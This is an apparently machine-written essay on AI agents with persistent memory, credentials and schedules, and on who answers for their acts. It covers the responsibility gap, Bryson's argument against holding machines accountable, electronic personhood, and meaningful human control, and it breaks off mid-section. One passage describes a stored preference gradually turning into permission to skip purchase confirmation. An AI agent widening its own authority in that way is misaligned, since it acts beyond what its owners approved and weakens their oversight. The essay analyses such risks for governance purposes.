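# Withholding persistent agency from AI so that humans stay responsible

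## What persistent agency is and why responsibility is at stake

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model, today usually a large language model, to carry out tasks by taking actions such as running code, sending messages or moving money. Persistent agency is such a system's ability to keep memory, goals, permissions and an identity from one task to the next, and to act on them without a new human request. Some writers on the ethics and law of AI think people should withhold this ability, or at least never hold a machine responsible for its own acts, so that responsibility stays with humans. Others think that lasting agents are useful, hard to avoid and perhaps easier to hold to account than systems that keep nothing between tasks. The dispute draws on the philosophy of responsibility, the law of persons and things, and the engineering of these systems.

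A small firm could use AI to help with a month of supplier invoices in two ways. In the first, a clerk submits each invoice as a new request, along with the purchase order and the supplier's details. The system checks the figures and proposes a ledger entry, which the clerk reads before making the payment. The system carries nothing over to the next invoice. In the second, the firm sets up a standing agent at the start of the month and gives it payment credentials. Every night, without a new request from anyone, the agent opens the inbox, matches invoices against orders and pays those that pass. It also keeps notes, such as that one supplier always bills in two parts and that another's freight charge is normal.

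### Where persistence comes from

Both versions may run on the same model. A language model takes in text and produces text, and one call leaves nothing in the model for the next call to use. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who call its Claude models directly, describes the interface as stateless by default, so the developer's software sends the full conversation history with each request. OpenAI's developer documentation calls each text generation request "independent and stateless". The user sees a continuing conversation, but the model receives a longer transcript at every turn. Anthropic lets developers write the model's earlier replies themselves, so the transcript may include replies the model never gave.

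Anything that lasts longer is kept in the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, files, memory and schedules. Model providers now sell much of this software ready-made. OpenAI offers stored conversations, each with a durable identifier that developers can reuse across sessions, devices or jobs. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering account of the company's hosted agent service, describes a fuller system with three separate parts. The session is a log of everything that has happened, and the software only ever adds to it. The harness is the loop that calls the model and passes its requests to the right tools. The sandbox is where code runs and files change. Credentials can stay in a vault outside the sandbox, and a proxy fetches them when the agent calls an outside service, so the model never handles them.

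Long tasks often outgrow the context window, the text a model can consider at once. The scaffold can then apply compaction, which replaces earlier material in the window with a summary, or the model can write notes to files for later sessions. Compaction leaves the session log untouched, so the software can still fetch the original material from it. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event without needing anything from the old one. This design preserves a record and the permissions attached to it.

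Version two is close to products already on sale. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* announces agents that run on a timer with stored credentials. It gives the example of a company, Ando, whose agents monitor hiring and sales channels, follow up on next steps when they are due and send meeting reminders. The service starts a new session each time the timer fires, so a schedule and a credential can persist even when the conversation does not. A developer who also wants memory has to add it.

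Persistent agency thus has parts that a developer can supply or leave out separately:

- Memory: records from earlier tasks that the system can use in later ones, such as the note about the freight charge.
- Standing goals: an objective that outlasts any one task, such as keeping suppliers paid on time.
- Standing authority: a permission that holds until someone withdraws it or it expires, such as the payment credential.
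- Self-starting action: a timer or trigger that begins work without a person's request.
- Continuing identity: a name, account or log that marks tonight's run and last week's as runs of the same agent.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, is the broadest attempt so far to define what counts as persistent state. Under its definition, an agent is always-on if its identity survives a restart, it owns durable state that it can change, and it uses that state in later actions. Notes that the agent never reads again do not count. Running time does not matter, so an agent that runs once a day qualifies if its actions depend on state from earlier days, while one that runs continuously but resets between requests does not. The category is somewhat wider than persistent agency, because it also includes an assistant that stores facts about a user but acts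 only when the user opens a session.

Their list of persistent state includes much more than memory. It covers what the agent carries forward, such as facts, preferences, learned procedures, open commitments and trigger conditions. It also covers the terms attached to those items: who authorised them, for which tasks, where they came from, and how someone could delete or reverse them. Finally, it covers effects already in the world, such as a payment, which the agent no longer controls but which people must be able to trace to the record that led to it. If someone wipes the invoice agent's notes, its payment credential still works, and revoking that credential does not bring back money already sent.

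These kinds of state also interact. Ding and colleagues describe how, over many harmless exchanges, a stored preference for fast checkout can turn into permission to skip confirmation on a purchase. They found little research on such problems. Of the 435 works they reviewed, 269 dealt with retrieving stored state, 72 with what authorises that state to influence an action, and 27 with ways to roll back decisions caused by bad state. Their searches deliberately over-sampled work on governance, so their search method is unlikely to explain the imbalance.

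### Four relations to a harm

Suppose that on the twenty-third the standing agent pays a forged invoice, which carries a real supplier's name and a thief's account number. In the first week the clerk had approved a genuine change of bank details for that supplier, and the agent had stored a note that such changes were acceptable. Everyday speech uses the word "responsible" for several different relations to the loss:

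- To cause the loss is to be part of what brought it about, which is true of the thief, the agent and the stored note alike.
- To be responsible for it is to have had enough knowledge and control that blame is fair.
- To be accountable for it is to owe others an explanation and to face sanctions if the explanation fails.
- To be liable for it is to bear the legal consequences, sometimes without any fault.

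These relations often fall on different parties. The firm may still owe the real supplier the money although nobody there did anything blameworthy, and a finance manager may have to explain a payment they never saw. In this debate, an accountable agent is an entity that a society or legal system holds answerable for its own acts and can question and sanction. The AI researcher Joanna Bryson uses "moral agent" in a similar sense, to mean something a society deems responsible for its actions.

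No legal system yet treats AI in this way. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, report that wherever the law has ruled on the matter, AI systems are objects of the law, not subjects. When an object does harm, the law traces the harm back to a subject, for instance through product liability or an animal owner's no-fault liability, or else treats it as an act of God. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, reaches a similar conclusion about AI agents. The model returns text and keeps no memory of past exchanges, the scaffold accepts that text and acts on it, and the agent's owner has ultimate responsibility. Burgess also calls the model and the scaffold "responsible" for what each accepts, but in a sense closer to causing an outcome than to being fairly blamed for it.

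A legislature can therefore decide by rule who is liable, and in the invoice case a court would usually have someone to hold liable. Deciding who can fairly be blamed is harder, and two philosophical papers explain why.

### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argues from the principle that people are not responsible for what they could not control. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine transfers control to the operator through a manual that specifies what the machine will do, and is responsible if the machine does something else. This arrangement fails for machines that learn while in use. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that stores images of the ground it has crossed, with estimates of how hard the crossing was, and later drives into a hole because it relied on them. The operator did not command this, the programmer's method was sound, and the rover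 acquired the data behind its decision only after landing. Matthias uses the term "responsibility gap" for cases where nobody had enough control to be justly blamed, and he considers it unrealistic to give up such machines.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies the problem to an autonomous weapon that knowingly bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned the buyers of its limits, and they could not predict the choices of a system that learns. The commander's orders influenced the attack but did not determine it. The machine is not a suitable target for blame, because punishment requires something that can suffer in a way that people find morally compelling. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control but are not responsible for what they do. Since a just war requires that someone can be held responsible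 for each death, Sparrow concludes that deploying these weapons would be unethical.

Removing persistence would narrow this gap but not close it, because only part of the gap depends on persistence. The rover's stored images are a memory, and so is the invoice agent's note about bank details, which entered the system during use and shaped a later act that nobody reviewed. The argument applies much less to version one, because the clerk supplies the material for each request and approves the result. But Matthias also points to neural networks that nobody can read directly and to machines too fast for a person to supervise. A stateless system that paid thousands of invoices an hour would have both features. Sparrow's point about punishment does not depend on memory either, since a longer record would not make a machine able to suffer.

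The obvious reply to both papers is that whoever chose to put the machine to work is responsible for what it does. Matthias concedes in a note that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning elevator without adequate warning, but treats this as separate from responsibility for what the elevator then does. Sparrow considers a comparison with artillery, where the officer who orders fire accepts the risk of stray shells, but rejects it for weapons that really choose their own targets. The reply is stronger for the invoice agent than for Sparrow's weapon, because a firm that grants payment credentials with no spending limit and no review has taken a risk it could easily have reduced.

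### Whether the same agent is still there

Persistence can also support accountability. Questioning or sanctioning an agent for an act seems to require that the same agent is still there. Version one has no such agent to question in April about a proposal made in March. A new call to the model can produce an explanation, but only from whatever records a person supplies. Version two at least keeps a log and notes. Ding and colleagues make identity one of their conditions partly for this reason, and they add an obligation called temporal accountability. Where the state has real consequences, the system should be able to record what information it had, when it had it and why it acted. Such a record helps people trace a bad payment, but it does not by itself make the software able to answer for it.

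It is also not obvious what would have to stay the same for an agent to persist. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* describes an agent as a definition, consisting of a model, instructions and tools, that a developer creates once and refers to by an identifier across many sessions. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a memory store that several agents can share. If the firm replaced the model mid-month and kept the notes, or copied the notes to a second agent, it would be unclear which AI agent had paid the forged invoice. Alexander and colleagues accordingly discuss legal personhood only for future systems that are "suitably individuated".

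### Three separate claims

Arguments about persistent agency often run three claims together:

1. People should not hold machines accountable for their acts.
2. Humans must keep control of what AI systems do.
3. AI systems should not persist from one task to the next.

A person can hold any one of these claims without the others. A firm that accepts the first can still run version two and answer for every payment itself. It can do this even with little control over the payments, just as a dog's owner may have to pay for a bite they could not have prevented. Someone who cares mainly about the second might allow the standing agent but cap its payments and review them weekly. They might also want the agent to be accountable, since firms both supervise their clerks and hold them to account. The third claim can rest on privacy or security alone, and a system that satisfies it can still pay invoices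 overnight without supervision.

Bryson argues for the first claim. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argue for the second. They require that a system respond to human reasons and that its actions be traceable to a person who understands it. Neither argument requires stateless design, in which each task starts from what humans supply and leaves nothing the system can use later, so getting from either argument to the third claim takes a further argument.

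## Bryson's case against building accountable machines

Joanna Bryson, Professor of Ethics and Technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, thinks people should not hold machines responsible for their acts, or build machines that would deserve to be held responsible. She came to the question through engineering work in the mid-1990s on a humanoid robot that did not function at all. Well-educated colleagues told her, unprompted, that it would be unethical to unplug it. She tells the story in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), a chapter in a book on artificial companions. By "slaves" she means servants whom someone owns, not people whom someone owns, and she thinks having servants is good only if it dehumanises nobody.

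Bryson cares about ownership because it determines who is responsible for harm. People design, make, own and operate robots, and they set a robot's goals either directly or by deciding how it will learn. When an ordinary tool causes damage, the operator is usually at fault, or the manufacturer if the tool was defective. She sees no reason to change this rule for tools that can sense and decide. Nobody expects moral agency from a cash machine or a dishwasher, and she thinks an autonomous gun is more dangerous than these but no more of a moral agent. She compares blaming a robot to blaming the American privates who abused detainees at Iraq's Abu Ghraib prison as "bad apples" while ignoring the chain of command that created their working conditions.

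One of Bryson's examples involves no advanced AI. A machine at an unstaffed railway station may sell tickets in more languages than a rural clerk could. But when the six o'clock train on a Sunday morning fails to stop, nobody is there to apologise or to find passengers a taxi to the airport. The railway is now responsible only for what the machine can do, rather than what a person could reasonably do, and it chose how much to spend on the machine.

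### The argument step by step

Bryson gave the position its fullest philosophical form in 2018. The argument has five steps:

1. AI systems and ethical systems are both human artefacts, and people can redesign either.
2. A society therefore chooses a machine's moral status and does not discover it.
3. Whoever makes something intentionally is responsible for what it does.
4. Moving that responsibility to the machine benefits the people who sell and operate it, and harms the society around them.
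5. People should therefore neither build machines to be moral agents nor recognise them as moral agents.

The first two steps depend on Bryson's unusual definition of "ethics" as the set of behaviours by which a society maintains itself, including those that mark who belongs to it. On this definition, having moral status means holding a position that a society has assigned. Societies already assign such positions to objects: Muslims treat any copy of the Koran with respect, and the United States has laws about the treatment of its flag. Societies also decide who is responsible. Adults answer for children up to a fixed age, for example, though people disagree about what that age should be.

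Nothing in the nature of machines prevents a legislature from declaring a robot a moral agent. Bryson asks who would benefit if it did, and she applies two tests to any answer. The resulting moral system should be coherent, which rules out demands that nobody can meet, and it should change existing norms as little as possible. She admits that the second test is less definitive.

Bryson also points out that a society can design machines to fit its moral rules, whereas with natural creatures such as whales it can only adjust the rules. She complains that the philosophers David Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh, who also hold that people construct moral status, neglect the fact that people construct the machines too.

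The third step addresses the responsibility gap, Matthias's claim that a machine that learns during use can escape everyone's control, so that nobody is fairly to blame for what it does. Bryson denies that learning has this effect. Engineers may not know what each part of a trained model represents, but they understand the principles of optimisation behind it and have established ways to test whether a system performs to an acceptable standard. Designers have a duty to observe and account for any unexpected effects in operation. A person who deliberately avoids seeing the outcome of an intentional act is still responsible for it, and this is usually called wilful negligence. Losing control by accident may reduce the penalty, as when a driver who kills someone is guilty of manslaughter rather than murder, but the driver is still responsible for the death.

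Bryson's reasoning identifies who should have been watching the agent, but is less helpful on who could have known about the problem. The invoice agent stored its note about changed bank details after the firm had started using it, so no test before sale would have revealed the note. The firm could have reviewed the agent's notes every week, and by Bryson's reasoning it is responsible for not doing so. In that case the firm is responsible for poor supervision, which is a lesser fault than choosing to pay a thief.

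### Moral actions and moral agents

Bryson does not deny that machines can act well or badly. On her definition, an individual takes a moral action when three conditions hold:

- The situation allows that individual more than one possible action.
- The society considers at least one of those actions more socially beneficial than the others.
- The individual can recognise which action is beneficial, or at least socially approved, and can act on that information.

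She made the definition broad on purpose. It covers monkeys that call out when they find food, in groups that punish those who keep quiet, and dogs that know they should stay off the sofa. It also covers the invoice agent, because the agent can pay a suspicious invoice or hold it for review, the firm and its suppliers would prefer it to hold the invoice, and a developer can train it to notice the signs and act on them.

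Responsibility for the action is a separate matter, because Bryson defines a moral agent as whoever society deems responsible. A small child or a dog may know that it could have done better, yet the law in rich countries holds neither responsible. Unlike machines, children grow into the adults who make up the society, and as they grow, their demands to act for themselves become harder to refuse and safer to grant. Companies generally build AI systems in their final form and sell them. Bryson doubts that a society could sustain itself if it handed responsibility to things that people can specify, build, buy and sell.

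She then asks whether it would be moral to build a machine that would, of its own volition, choose anything but the most moral action. She calls this a trick question, and the trick is in the words "of its own volition". Bryson takes her account of freedom from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argues that human behaviour has become so complex that attributing it to the person is the best explanation anyone can give. On this account, a machine could act of its own volition only if its makers had already obscured its decisions so thoroughly that nobody could predict them. People would then have to impose sanctions on the machine until it learned to behave. If it acts as its makers intended, they are responsible, as they would be with any other tool. Either way, the moral question concerns the makers, because they chose the machine's behaviour or chose to make it unpredictable.

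The philosopher Deborah Johnson had reached a similar conclusion in her 2006 paper "Computer systems: Moral entities but not moral agents". Johnson grants that computer systems have intentionality, in that they are directed at ends, but traces it to the intentional acts of their designers. This makes them part of moral life in a way that a falling rock is not. She holds that moral action is an exercise of freedom. Bryson quotes this with approval but defines freedom as a capacity for choice that a society recognises, which turns a claim about what computers are into a claim about how people agree to treat them. A reader who finds Bryson's definition of ethics too loose could still reach Bryson's practical conclusion from Johnson's argument.

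### Electronic persons

The fourth step, about who gains and who loses, became a practical question in February 2017, when the European Parliament adopted a resolution on robots. It asked the European Commission to consider a range of legal solutions, including giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The resolution was not binding. An earlier version stated that robots' autonomy made the ordinary rules of liability insufficient, but in the adopted text this was only a question. Bryson and two legal scholars, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, published a reply the same year.

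Bryson, Diamantis and Grant accept that a legal system can make almost anything a legal person. Companies are legal persons, New Zealand has given this status to a river, and Ecuador's constitution gives rights to nature. Lawmakers can also grant a legal person some rights and duties and withhold others. The three worry that a legal person can have duties without being open to a successful claim for breaching them. The International Court of Justice advised in the late 1940s that the United Nations could bring claims as a legal person, but it took another half-century to confirm that the UN was also responsible for its own breaches. They report that there is still no reliable procedure for suing an international organisation.

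Their most instructive case is the International Tin Council, through which a group of states tried to corner the world tin market. The Council borrowed heavily and could not pay its debts when the price of tin collapsed. Its creditors tried to recover the money from the member states, but the English courts found that the contracts were with the Council alone, and that no rule of English or international law made the states liable to the creditors. Courts can sometimes hold the people who control a company liable for its obligations, which lawyers call piercing the veil, but they do it rarely and unpredictably.

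Electronic persons could cause the same trouble in two ways. People might use a robot as a shield by assigning it the activities most likely to lead to a lawsuit. Or a robot might operate with no human directing it, so a court that pierced the veil would find nobody behind it. Suppose the law made the invoice agent an electronic person with €10,000 of its own, and it paid a forged invoice for €40,000. The supplier could recover only €10,000 unless the law also held the firm liable. The law could require whoever creates a robot to fund its account, but the money could later be withdrawn. When a human cannot pay, a court can use other measures, up to prison, but these would have little or no effect on a robot.

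Bryson, Diamantis and Grant allow that very careful planning might find a way to hold a robot to account, and that the benefits could in theory outweigh the drawbacks. Their case is therefore practical, and a scheme that always kept a solvent human or company answerable for the machine would answer much of it. Some legislatures have since ruled out AI personhood by statute, while some scholars still propose versions of it.

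### Why penalties do not reach software

Bryson later gave a more general reason for rejecting electronic persons. After a reader asked what measures would make such persons legally accountable, she replied briefly in a blog post that none could. *The Artificial Intelligence of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a handbook chapter for lawyers, gives the longer version. Bryson thinks the law's main purpose is to keep order by using penalties to dissuade people from doing wrong. Many people think it exists mainly to compensate victims, which a machine with money could do. Penalties work on humans because nearly all humans have a deep aversion to losing social status and years of a short life. Bryson holds that no programmer can give a machine the aversion that makes jail a punishment, even though it is easy to write a program that asks not to go to jail.

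Bryson illustrates this with a robot fitted with a bomb, a camera and a timer. The bomb explodes if the camera detects no humans or other robots for ten minutes. Adding these parts might not change the robot's behaviour at all, though someone who imagines being the robot might think isolation would deter it far more than it deters a person. Even if the robot could reason about its situation, she argues, it would feel no fear, although it might start to favour plans that finish sooner.

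The law seems to deter companies even though they are artificial, but Bryson argues that this works only because the humans who really control a company suffer when it does wrong. A company without such humans is a shell company, a legal person that someone has set up to fail, for instance after laundering money. An AI system that answered for its own acts would be, in Bryson's words, "the ultimate shell company". She concludes that whoever decides to let a system operate autonomously must be the one who pays the fine or goes to prison.

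The same idea appears in *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, the slides for Bryson's keynote at an international conference on autonomous agents in May 2026. She sorts entities by whether they can know and carry out the law, and by whether they are unique and vulnerable. Most humans and many companies meet both criteria, and they have rights and obligations. A shell company can carry out the law but has nothing to lose. The slides define responsibility as a property that a society's moral agents assign to each other, which implies that these agents are peers, and one slide is headed "Robots Are Not Peers".

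Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, apply the argument to government offices. Officials follow professional rules partly because promotion, dismissal and prison matter to them, so a bureaucracy depends on its members responding to penalties. They add that this responsiveness rests on traits, such as the ability to suffer, that many people think make a being a moral patient, something whose well-being others must look after. Anyone who wants to build an accountable machine therefore faces a dilemma. The machine's accountability is a sham if penalties do not matter to it, but if they do, its makers have probably created something that can suffer so that others can punish it.

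The deterrence argument is less secure in one respect, because Bryson moves from the claim that a machine feels no aversion to the different claim that nothing can dissuade it. She allows that the robot with the bomb might change its plans, and in her trick question people sanction an unpredictable machine until it learns. Penalties during training do change how AI systems behave. A long-running agent with a budget to protect might also treat a fine as a cost to avoid, without feeling anything about it. The argument still holds in a narrower form, because developers would control how the agent responds. A fine would affect the agent only if a developer had built it to protect its budget, and the developer could later change that setting or replace the agent with a copy. The court's power over the machine would therefore depend on people whom the court could have penalised directly.

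### What designers should do

Humans can answer for machines only if they can find out what the machines did. Bryson treats this as ordinary engineering. A developer chooses the learning algorithm, training data and tests, decides when the system is ready for release, and can record each of these decisions. The system can log its operations as it runs, including what it perceived and decided. Bryson also wants developers to encrypt and guarantee the documentation, and compares the logs to a company's account books, which let others hold the company to account for its finances while its executives remain answerable for what the books contain.

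Bryson argues that a large trained model can be audited even if, as developers sometimes object, nobody can explain its inner workings. She points out that a company's auditor looks for evidence that people followed proper procedures, not for an account of their brain cells. Investigators can vary the inputs to even a wholly opaque system and record how its outputs change, and courts already work with probabilities in medical cases. She suggests that the law treat a failure to build in measures for such scrutiny as negligence.

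Schmitz and Bryson use the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement in which responsibility is lost between an AI system and the institution around it. They blame such sinks on the design of the technology and the institution, and reject the view that AI makes them inevitable. Their framework requires that lines of accountability remain human, clear and just, and that the people who work with a system be able to verify that it is functioning correctly. It also requires that an office introduce AI only where doing so does not weaken the office's ability to carry out legislation legitimately or to provide long-term stability. This last condition could rule out even a perfectly logged system, for instance one that replaced so many officials that nobody remained to question an improper order.

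Bryson also wants transparency to stop people from mistaking machines for persons. She thinks a robot should not look human if its makers can avoid it, and its owner should be able to inspect its program as well as talk to it. The robot need not constantly remind people of what it is, as long as anyone who wants to know can find out. Her keynote slides report a pilot study in which making a humanoid robot's workings visible improved people's understanding of it and made it seem less autonomous. The researchers call the results preliminary, so the study offers modest support for the idea that design can correct the impression that a machine acts for itself.

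In *How Society Can Maintain Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence*, Bryson and Theodorou consider the legal and technical problems of control fairly well understood, and think the main difficulty is finding the social and political will to assign accountability. Bryson has since applied this point to defence in a chapter for a NATO series, where she argues that humans must create and safeguard the rules for AI in international security (summarised in Hertie School's *Human-centred control of AI is both possible and necessary*, 2026). Bryson (2026) says the chapter is meant to help NATO members cooperate by showing that human control of AI is achievable and by comparing American and European ways of governing it.

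Her proposals also protect people from acquiring duties to machines. In the 2010 chapter, she argues that builders must make robots to which owners owe nothing. A robot can detect and report rough treatment without suffering, and it can treat failure at a task as a planning problem without distress. Its body should come from a production line, and a wireless network should continuously back up its "brain" offsite. Then nobody would hesitate between saving a person and saving a robot from a burning building.

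### What the argument implies about memory

That last proposal is hard to reconcile with stateless design, because Bryson wants the robot's memories and experience kept off-site so that it can "function as before" in a new body after a fire. In the keynote slides she goes further and gives "no autosave" as an example of badly designed AI. She groups such a system with animals, among the things that are unique and vulnerable but cannot carry out the law. People may start to feel that they owe protection to a machine whose memories exist in only one place, because it is irreplaceable, and copying the memories removes that reason.

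A stateless machine would also be replaceable, because it accumulates nothing that could be lost in a fire. Bryson's aim is therefore compatible with either design, but she recommends a memory that lasts.

Bryson gives memory no special moral weight elsewhere in her work either. The slides describe the agent architecture she developed in the 1990s, in which modules for sensing, action and memory provide agency, and a separate structure of priorities provides autonomy. In the 2018 argument she uses "conscious" to mean only able to act on memories of individual events, and she says this implies no moral status. By that definition, an invoice agent that consults its notes about past payments is conscious, but it is still the firm's property and responsibility.

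The slides also depict a chatbot sold as a "friend", with a large model, a layer of trained restrictions and a "user-specific memory". The next slide multiplies this arrangement by two billion users. Bryson calls it "by no means autonomous". On this view, storing facts about each user does not turn a company's product into two billion independent agents. Her diagram has no standing goal or timer, so her judgment applies more clearly to a chatbot with memory than to an agent that starts work on its own.

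Bryson comes closer to a worry about persistence in two places. Her 2018 argument compares a society like the present one with an imagined one in which companies sell robots as legal persons, with enough memory and motivation to organise themselves, for example as a union. She objects to the combination of memory, motives and legal status rather than to memory alone. She also predicts that any technological agent that taught itself would soon develop preferences suited to machines and not to humans. She raises this against people who hope AI will carry on human values after humanity is gone, but it would also be a reason for caution about any agent that keeps learning without supervision.

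The abstract for Bryson's 2026 keynote, *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, addresses present-day agents most directly. Bryson describes experienced builders of such systems watching in horror as ordinary users hand passwords and credit cards to "systems no one has validated". She is objecting to standing authority, one part of persistent agency, and her objection would also apply to the firm that gave its invoice agent a payment credential. But she objects because nobody has checked the systems, which leaves room for a validated agent with a credential, a log and an owner who answers for it. Bryson supports keeping responsibility with humans in the 2010 chapter, the replies to the European Parliament, the 2018 argument and the keynote, but she doesn't call for systems that forget in any of them.

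### Whether moral status is a choice

Much of the criticism of Bryson concerns her claim that a society chooses what moral status to give a machine. Many people think that whether a being can suffer is a fact about it, and that a society that ignores this fact is making a mistake. Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, assumes that moral worth does not depend on what a creature is made of. Petersen suspects that serious moral consideration begins with the ability to learn, because a creature that learns must compare how it wants things to be with how they are. If that is right, an agent that improves from one task to the next has a better claim to consideration than one that starts over each time, whatever its society has decided.

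Bryson defines ethics as whatever maintains a society, which leaves her open to an objection. By this definition, a slave-owning society has an ethics too, and its members made no moral error by its own standards. Bryson accepts a similar consequence even for Nazi Germany, but she says that people can still compare societies as long as they name the measure, such as equality or the coherence of the laws. This will not satisfy readers who think slavery was wrong by any measure.

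Bryson's better reply does not depend on the definition. Even if suffering is a fact and creates obligations, people still choose whether to build machines that suffer. If they build none, they can remain agnostic about machine experience without wronging anyone, unless one believes that unbuilt machines have a right to exist. People then decide how to design machines rather than what status to grant them. The argument works only if designers can tell which machines would suffer. Bryson points to programs that play chess and Go and says that none of today's proactive systems suffers. Few would disagree about chess programs, but the claim needs a separate argument for large models that learn their behaviour from human writing, because nobody specifies their motives one by one. Some researchers also think that human-like intelligence may require pain and social striving. Bryson sees no evidence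 for this, and says that if someone demonstrated it, people should stop and debate what to permit before going further.

Gunkel's criticism, as Birhane and van Dijk summarise it in *Robot Rights?* (2020), is that opposition to robot rights reveals the same habit of putting humans first that people have used to exclude slaves, women and foreigners from the category of the human. A related approach is the "relational turn", which *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) connects with Coeckelbergh. On this view, if people relate to robots as though they had rights, it may be wiser not to investigate whether they really do.

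Bryson does not trust such feelings as a guide, because people have them about plush toys and companies can exploit them for profit. She takes more seriously the worry, which goes back to Kant, that cruelty to human-like things makes people crueller to humans. To prevent this, people can treat the machines as human, or makers can ensure that everyone sees that they are not. She recommends the second. Birhane and van Dijk add a sharper reply to Gunkel. They argue that slavery was wrong because it used people as instruments, and that a robot is a prime example of an instrument, so listing robots alongside slaves and women as excluded groups degrades the people on the list.

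Birhane and van Dijk do object to Bryson's title, though. They argue that only something already human can be dehumanised, so calling a robot a slave means first humanising it and then enslaving it. They cite the psychologist Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which volunteers believed they were giving painful electric shocks to a man who was really an actor. The actor was unhurt, but some volunteers were traumatised by what they thought they had done. Similarly, someone who treats a robot as a slave does the robot no injustice but becomes, in their own experience, a slave owner. This is a fair objection to the word "slave", but it barely weakens Bryson's argument, which requires only that robots be tools with owners. Birhane and van Dijk also agree with Bryson that human welfare should come first.

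### Servants that want to serve

Petersen's paper defends robot servitude, so it might seem to be on Bryson's side. It considers "non-human persons" whom engineers design from scratch to want to do the jobs humans dislike, such as a robot that finds the smell of clean laundry intensely rewarding. The usual objection is that if this were acceptable, it would also be acceptable to engineer humans who longed to do laundry, and almost everyone finds that repellent. Petersen answers by asking what exactly would be wrong with engineering such humans, and argues that each explanation either fails or does not apply to robots:

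- For a follower of Kant, a being that autonomously chooses laundry is pursuing its own ends, and a being without autonomy is no more a victim than a washing machine.
- For a follower of Aristotle, such humans would miss the life proper to human beings, but robots have no natural way of life to miss.
- For a follower of Mill, the wrong would be to replace a richer life with a poorer one, but building a laundry robot replaces nobody and adds a contented life to the world.

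Petersen admits that the last answer leads to an unsolved problem. If adding contented but limited lives never makes the world worse, it is hard to avoid what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that an enormous population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller, flourishing one.

Even if the defence succeeds, it supports a very different practice from Bryson's. Petersen's robots are persons, and he is strongly inclined to say that nobody can own them. He holds that if one reasoned its way out of its love of laundry, forcing it to continue would be slavery. Bryson defends ownership on the condition that the robot is not a person, and she answers the servitude objection by advising against building anything that could have a complaint. That is a sensible rule for builders, but it gives little guidance to an owner whose robot turns out to be a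 person.

Petersen also warns that people will have strong economic incentives to decide that servitude is harmless, and should therefore leave a wide margin for error. Dennett gives similar advice about anything that seems to act intentionally. Bryson replies to Dennett that such caution also has drawbacks. People have limited time and attention for others, so giving some to a machine leaves less for a neighbour or a child. An institution that treats its machines as persons can also shift blame onto them. These drawbacks are real, but they come mostly from treating robots as companions or culprits. A firm could refrain from cruelty to its invoice agent as a precaution and still answer for every payment the agent made.

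### When a machine is too complex to understand

Bryson concedes that one argument against her is persuasive in principle. In the long run, treating an opaque and complicated machine as a moral agent might be a simpler way to control it, and the benefits of such a machine might outweigh what humans lose by giving up some of their responsibility. She replies that nobody has demonstrated this, and that people should not give up responsibility based on speculation.

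The concession weakens the trick question, which implies that the makers of an unpredictable machine could have avoided building one. If the most useful systems are hard to predict however carefully people build them, transparency means giving up some usefulness. Bryson expects this loss to be small or temporary, because engineers often find transparent systems easier to maintain and extend. For opaque systems, she suggests testing inputs against outputs instead, but this is harder to do with a standing agent. The invoice agent's notes change every night, so a test run on Monday may not describe how the agent behaves on Friday.

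Controlling a machine with sanctions does not by itself excuse its owner. Dog trainers use rewards and reprimands because they work, but the owner is still liable if the dog bites. If sanctions turned out to be the best way to steer an opaque agent, a firm could likewise use them and remain responsible for what the agent does. Bryson's opponents would need a separate reason for excusing the firm.

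## Meaningful human control and how much autonomy it allows

Bryson argues that makers and owners should answer for their machines, but blaming them is fair only if they had some control over what the machines did. The demand for "meaningful human control" is an attempt to specify how much control is enough. It began in the debate over autonomous weapons, in a strict form that would rule out most standing agents. The philosophical account that later defined the phrase is much more permissive.

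In March 2013 the British government assured Parliament that weapon systems would always operate under human control. Article 36, a British organisation that works to prevent harm from weapons, replied the next month in *Killer Robots: UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons*. It pointed out that the promise excluded very little, because a human would set some parameters of the mission even for a fully autonomous weapon. It also quoted a Ministry of Defence document, according to which letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be only a small technical step, and would be entirely legal if the system had properly assessed the laws of war.

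Article 36 asked for meaningful human control over each individual attack, which it said required at least the following:

- Information: the operator and the planners know about the target area, the aims of the mission, the weapon's likely effects there, and why the system has proposed a given object as a target.
- Action: a human starts the attack by a positive act.
- Accountability: the people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for its outcome.

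One attack could cover several targets, but control would no longer be meaningful if a weapon carried out several attacks that each needed fresh thought about the target and its surroundings. The phrase "meaningful human control" soon spread without the words "individual attacks". UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, warned that this left unclear whether humans were supposed to control each attack, a weapon's critical functions or the weapon system as a whole.

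The same ambiguity matters for the invoice agent. Under Article 36's version, an informed clerk would have to approve every payment. The firm could keep the agent's notes but would have to give up its unattended nightly run. Control over the system as a whole might require only a spending limit and a monthly review.

### Guidance control

Governments and researchers widely accepted the principle, but few could say what it meant in practice. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to supply a theory from which engineers could derive design requirements. They argue that having a human "in the loop" is not enough. A person whose only task is to press a button when a light comes on is in the loop, but may have neither the information nor the options to change anything important. Even someone who can influence the outcome may misunderstand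 what the system can do.

They start from a theory of responsibility that the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. It belongs to compatibilism, the view that people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have ordinary causes. This choice makes it easier to defend delegating decisions to machines, because a compatibilist looks at the process that produced the action, and a machine can be part of that process. Someone who thinks responsibility depends on a special human power to escape causation may conclude that it disappears whenever a machine makes the decision.

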